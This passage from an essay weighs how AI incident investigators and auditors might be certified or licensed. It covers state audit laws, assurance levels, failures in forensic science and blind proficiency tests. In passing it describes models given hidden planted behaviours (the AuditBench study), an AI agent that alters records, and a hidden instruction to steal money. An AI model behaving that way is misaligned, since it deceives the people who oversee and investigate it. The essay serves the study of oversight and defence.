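An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether an organisation has suitable policies, assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its own performance. The clinic's vendor could satisfy such an auditor and still sell an assistant that renews the wrong drug. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for the companies that award ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including the competence of their auditors, but it doesn't qualify anyone to investigate an incident.

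The computer examiners' certificate is the best template because candidates have to work through problems whose answers the assessors already know. However, it covers the wrong kind of evidence for this work, and nobody seems to offer an equivalent for AI models.

These certificates still have some value, because a holder has probably learned how to document work and handle confidential material, which many researchers have never had to do. But the clinic would learn more by asking for an investigator's past reports, including one where they failed to find the cause.

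### Who may audit under the new laws

Governments have begun to set requirements for AI auditors. The new rules show what legislators accept as evidence of competence, although the rules contain little about investigating incidents.

#### Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the act.

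According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an auditor under the Illinois act must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A firm could apparently meet that part of the test by having hired such experts before, and the act doesn't specify how to judge them.

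Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Experience of other audits may not be enough because, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes, an AI audit involves complex judgements about how safe a model is and whether the developer's precautions work.

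The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor. A version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage fines a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to arrange an audit, but sets no fine for an auditor who does the job badly.

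#### California

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

An investigator probably wouldn't have to register just to find out why the clinic's assistant sent an order, but might have to if they also assessed whether the vendor had the controls that state law required.

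California's register works like a licence without an exam. Applicants must list any relevant certificates they have, but they don't need any. The people on an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, so California also applies the requirement to the team as a whole, but it doesn't say how a team should prove that it meets it.

Applicants must also explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy or reliability of their methods, but they don't have to make such claims.

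The rules on independence are more specific. An auditor can't assess a system that it helped to design or run. People can't work on a company's audit if they had a major role there in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months, and they can't negotiate for a job at the company during the audit. The auditor must describe any important gaps in its evidence or access, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Violations can lead to removal from the register and referral to the state's Attorney General.

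SB 813, which is voluntary, tells a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the company it assesses. Applicants must also disclose their proposed methods and metrics. An organisation could lose its status for misrepresenting its findings, keeping poor records or having weak cybersecurity.

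No company has to hire one of these organisations. One that does gets only a limited benefit in court, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm.

#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, sets even fewer requirements for auditors. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) doesn't specify what would make an auditor independent or competent.

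Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as corporate "self-policing". A company could therefore satisfy the accord with an evaluator that has METR's experience or one that has almost none.

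| | Competence | Independence | Consequence for a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring safety experts | No shared financial interest; pay can't depend on the result | No fine |
| California, AB 1405 | The team must have the necessary skills between them | Limits on auditing one's own work and on jobs with the company | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |
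| California, SB 813 | Enough technical expertise; detailed criteria due by January 2028 | Free from the company's control; pay can't depend on the result | Suspension or loss of status |
| White House accord | Not specified | "Independent", without a definition | None |

### Levels of assurance

An auditor's qualifications mean little unless readers also know how thorough the audit was. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, proposed four "AI assurance levels" in January 2026. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

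An earlier version of California's SB 813 took a simpler approach, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It had two kinds of standard, one for compliance with the law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The final text does not make this distinction.

Levels like AVERI's could help with incident investigations too. An investigator who spends three days with the clinic's logs could do good work at a low level, and the report's readers would know not to treat it as a full examination of the model. The level also affects who is qualified. Someone who can rebuild a timeline from reliable records may not know how to check records that a company or an AI agent has altered.

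A high level wouldn't make the findings accurate, so the report would still need to grade its confidence in each claim.

### Should investigators need a licence?

Certificates are optional, whereas licensing makes it illegal to do the work without a licence. The case for licensing is that customers can't easily recognise bad work. The clinic might hire the cheapest investigator, accept a confident report that blames the vendor, and learn of the mistake only when the same thing happens to another patient. Investigators also handle medical records and sometimes working attack code, and a licensing body could revoke the licence of anyone who leaked them.

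Auditors have already done bad work in compulsory AI audits, including a New York audit that relied on random scores. A licensing exam might not have stopped that audit, but a licensing body could have punished the auditor.

If the profession has no licence of its own, investigators can also fall under rules written for other professions. Texas requires a private investigator's licence for some businesses that analyse private computer data to find out who or what caused an injury. An investigator on the clinic's case might need one there, although the licence has nothing to do with understanding language models.

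#### The case for waiting

An exam needs correct answers, and researchers still disagree about some of the methods. An exam written in 2023 might have taught candidates to trust a model's chain of thought more than they should. Few people know enough to write a better one, and many of them work for AI developers or for groups that depend on developers for access.

Legislators may act before many people are qualified to do this work. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls California's laws a first step and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If demand rises that soon, a strict licence would leave companies competing for a handful of teams such as METR's.

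Businesses raised a similar objection to AB 1405 in 2025. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of a hearing, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce considered the bill premature because auditors had no objective standards to apply. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but it was right that auditors lacked such standards.

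Licensing can also protect the first profession to enter the field. California's AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. If an accountant breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. Accountants don't necessarily know how to examine a model, though their profession's standards do require competence and they have long experience of checking reluctant companies.

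*The AI Pecora Moment*, an article in Accounting Today, illustrates the risk. It argues that forensic accountants should claim this work, and describes a "forensic deposition" in which its author questioned AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about their own reliability. One system replied that the user couldn't fully verify its reliability. The article calls this reply a forensic finding and treats similar answers from the other systems as confirmation.

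The reply is true, but it isn't evidence of how often the system makes mistakes. A model can produce it because training rewarded modest answers, and an unreliable model could do so as easily as a reliable one. The author admits that similar training makes the systems' answers less independent, but still relies on their agreement. The article reports no error rate and no test against a known answer, so a professional licence would give the method authority that the evidence doesn't support.

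### What went wrong in forensic science

Older forensic fields show that experts can have credentials even when nobody has tested their methods. In 2009, a US National Research Council review for Congress concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

Bite-mark analysis is the clearest example. An American board had certified dentists in forensic work since 1976, but the council found no scientific basis for using a bite mark to identify one person and exclude everyone else. In 1992, testimony from a certified dentist helped convict Ray Krone of a murder in Arizona. He spent ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

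The certificate's holders had training and experience, but it assured jurors that the dentist was good at bite-mark analysis when the more important question was whether anybody could be good at it. A certificate in reading a model's motives from its chain of thought could mislead a court in the same way.

The council recommended compulsory certification that included proficiency tests, along with research into how accurate the methods were. This suggests that AI investigators should have to show that they can find the right answer before they are licensed.

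### Testing investigators on known causes

In a proficiency test, assessors would create incidents whose causes they know and see whether investigators can find them. A test based on the clinic might have several versions:

- The doctor's letter never reaches the retrieval store.
- The system prompt tells the assistant to avoid delays.
- Fine-tuning has taught the assistant to ignore letters of a certain type.
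- The assistant works properly, and a member of staff sends the order from its account.

Each candidate or team would receive the logs, the transcripts and the same level of access, without being told which version they had. The last version is included so that an investigator who always blames the AI will fail. The assessors would publish how often each team missed the cause and how often it blamed something that wasn't the cause, since the second error could make somebody lose a lawsuit.

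They should also check whether the team's confidence was justified. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average over all claims of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the team gave to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Giving 90% to a true claim scores 0.01, but giving 90% to a false one scores 0.81. A team that answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so a team with a higher average would have done better to express no opinion.

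Difficult tests can expose errors even in an established field. In a 1995 test for fingerprint examiners, 34 of 156 participants made at least one false identification, although some examiners had been telling courts that their method had an error rate of zero.

#### When a test would mislead

The score could depend more on the choice of cases than on the candidate. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this with their auditing agent in *AuditBench*. The table shows how often it found two of the planted behaviours:

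| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | Chat and reports from Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

A test made up mostly of models with the first behaviour would make Petri's reports look harmful, while one made up mostly of models with the second would make them look very helpful. Results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With its best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. Real faults may resemble neither kind, so a test needs faults with many different causes, including some taken from solved incidents.

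*AuditBench* would make a poor exam because its models and training data are public, so candidates could study them beforehand. Assessors would have to keep making new cases, which is expensive.

The number of cases also matters. A team that made no mistakes in 20 cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%, by the replay formula. Few teams could spare the time for 100 realistic incidents. Smaller cases that take a few hours would give better statistics, but they wouldn't show whether a team could cope with 1,300 transcripts.

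People also tend to take more care when they know somebody is testing them. An insurer could get round this by occasionally sending its investigators a staged claim among the real ones, if the investigators had agreed to this in advance. Even then, nobody would be threatening to sue over the answer, so the test wouldn't show how well a team resists pressure from a client.

Published error rates would go out of date quickly. If a team uses AI agents to read transcripts, its error rate depends partly on those agents, and a new model could suddenly raise or lower it. Each rate should therefore be published with the names of the tools as well as the people, and the team should be retested after a major change of tools.

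Judging a model's motive is the hardest skill to test, because assessors can't plant ordinary laziness with the same certainty as a hidden instruction to steal money. A team could be very good at tracing missing letters and bad prompts but poor at deciding whether a model knew it was breaking a rule, so assessors should score the two skills separately.

A California agency must publish criteria for verification organisations by January 2028, and SB 813 lets it ask applicants for evidence of competence. The agency could ask for results from blind tests and publish them even when they are poor.
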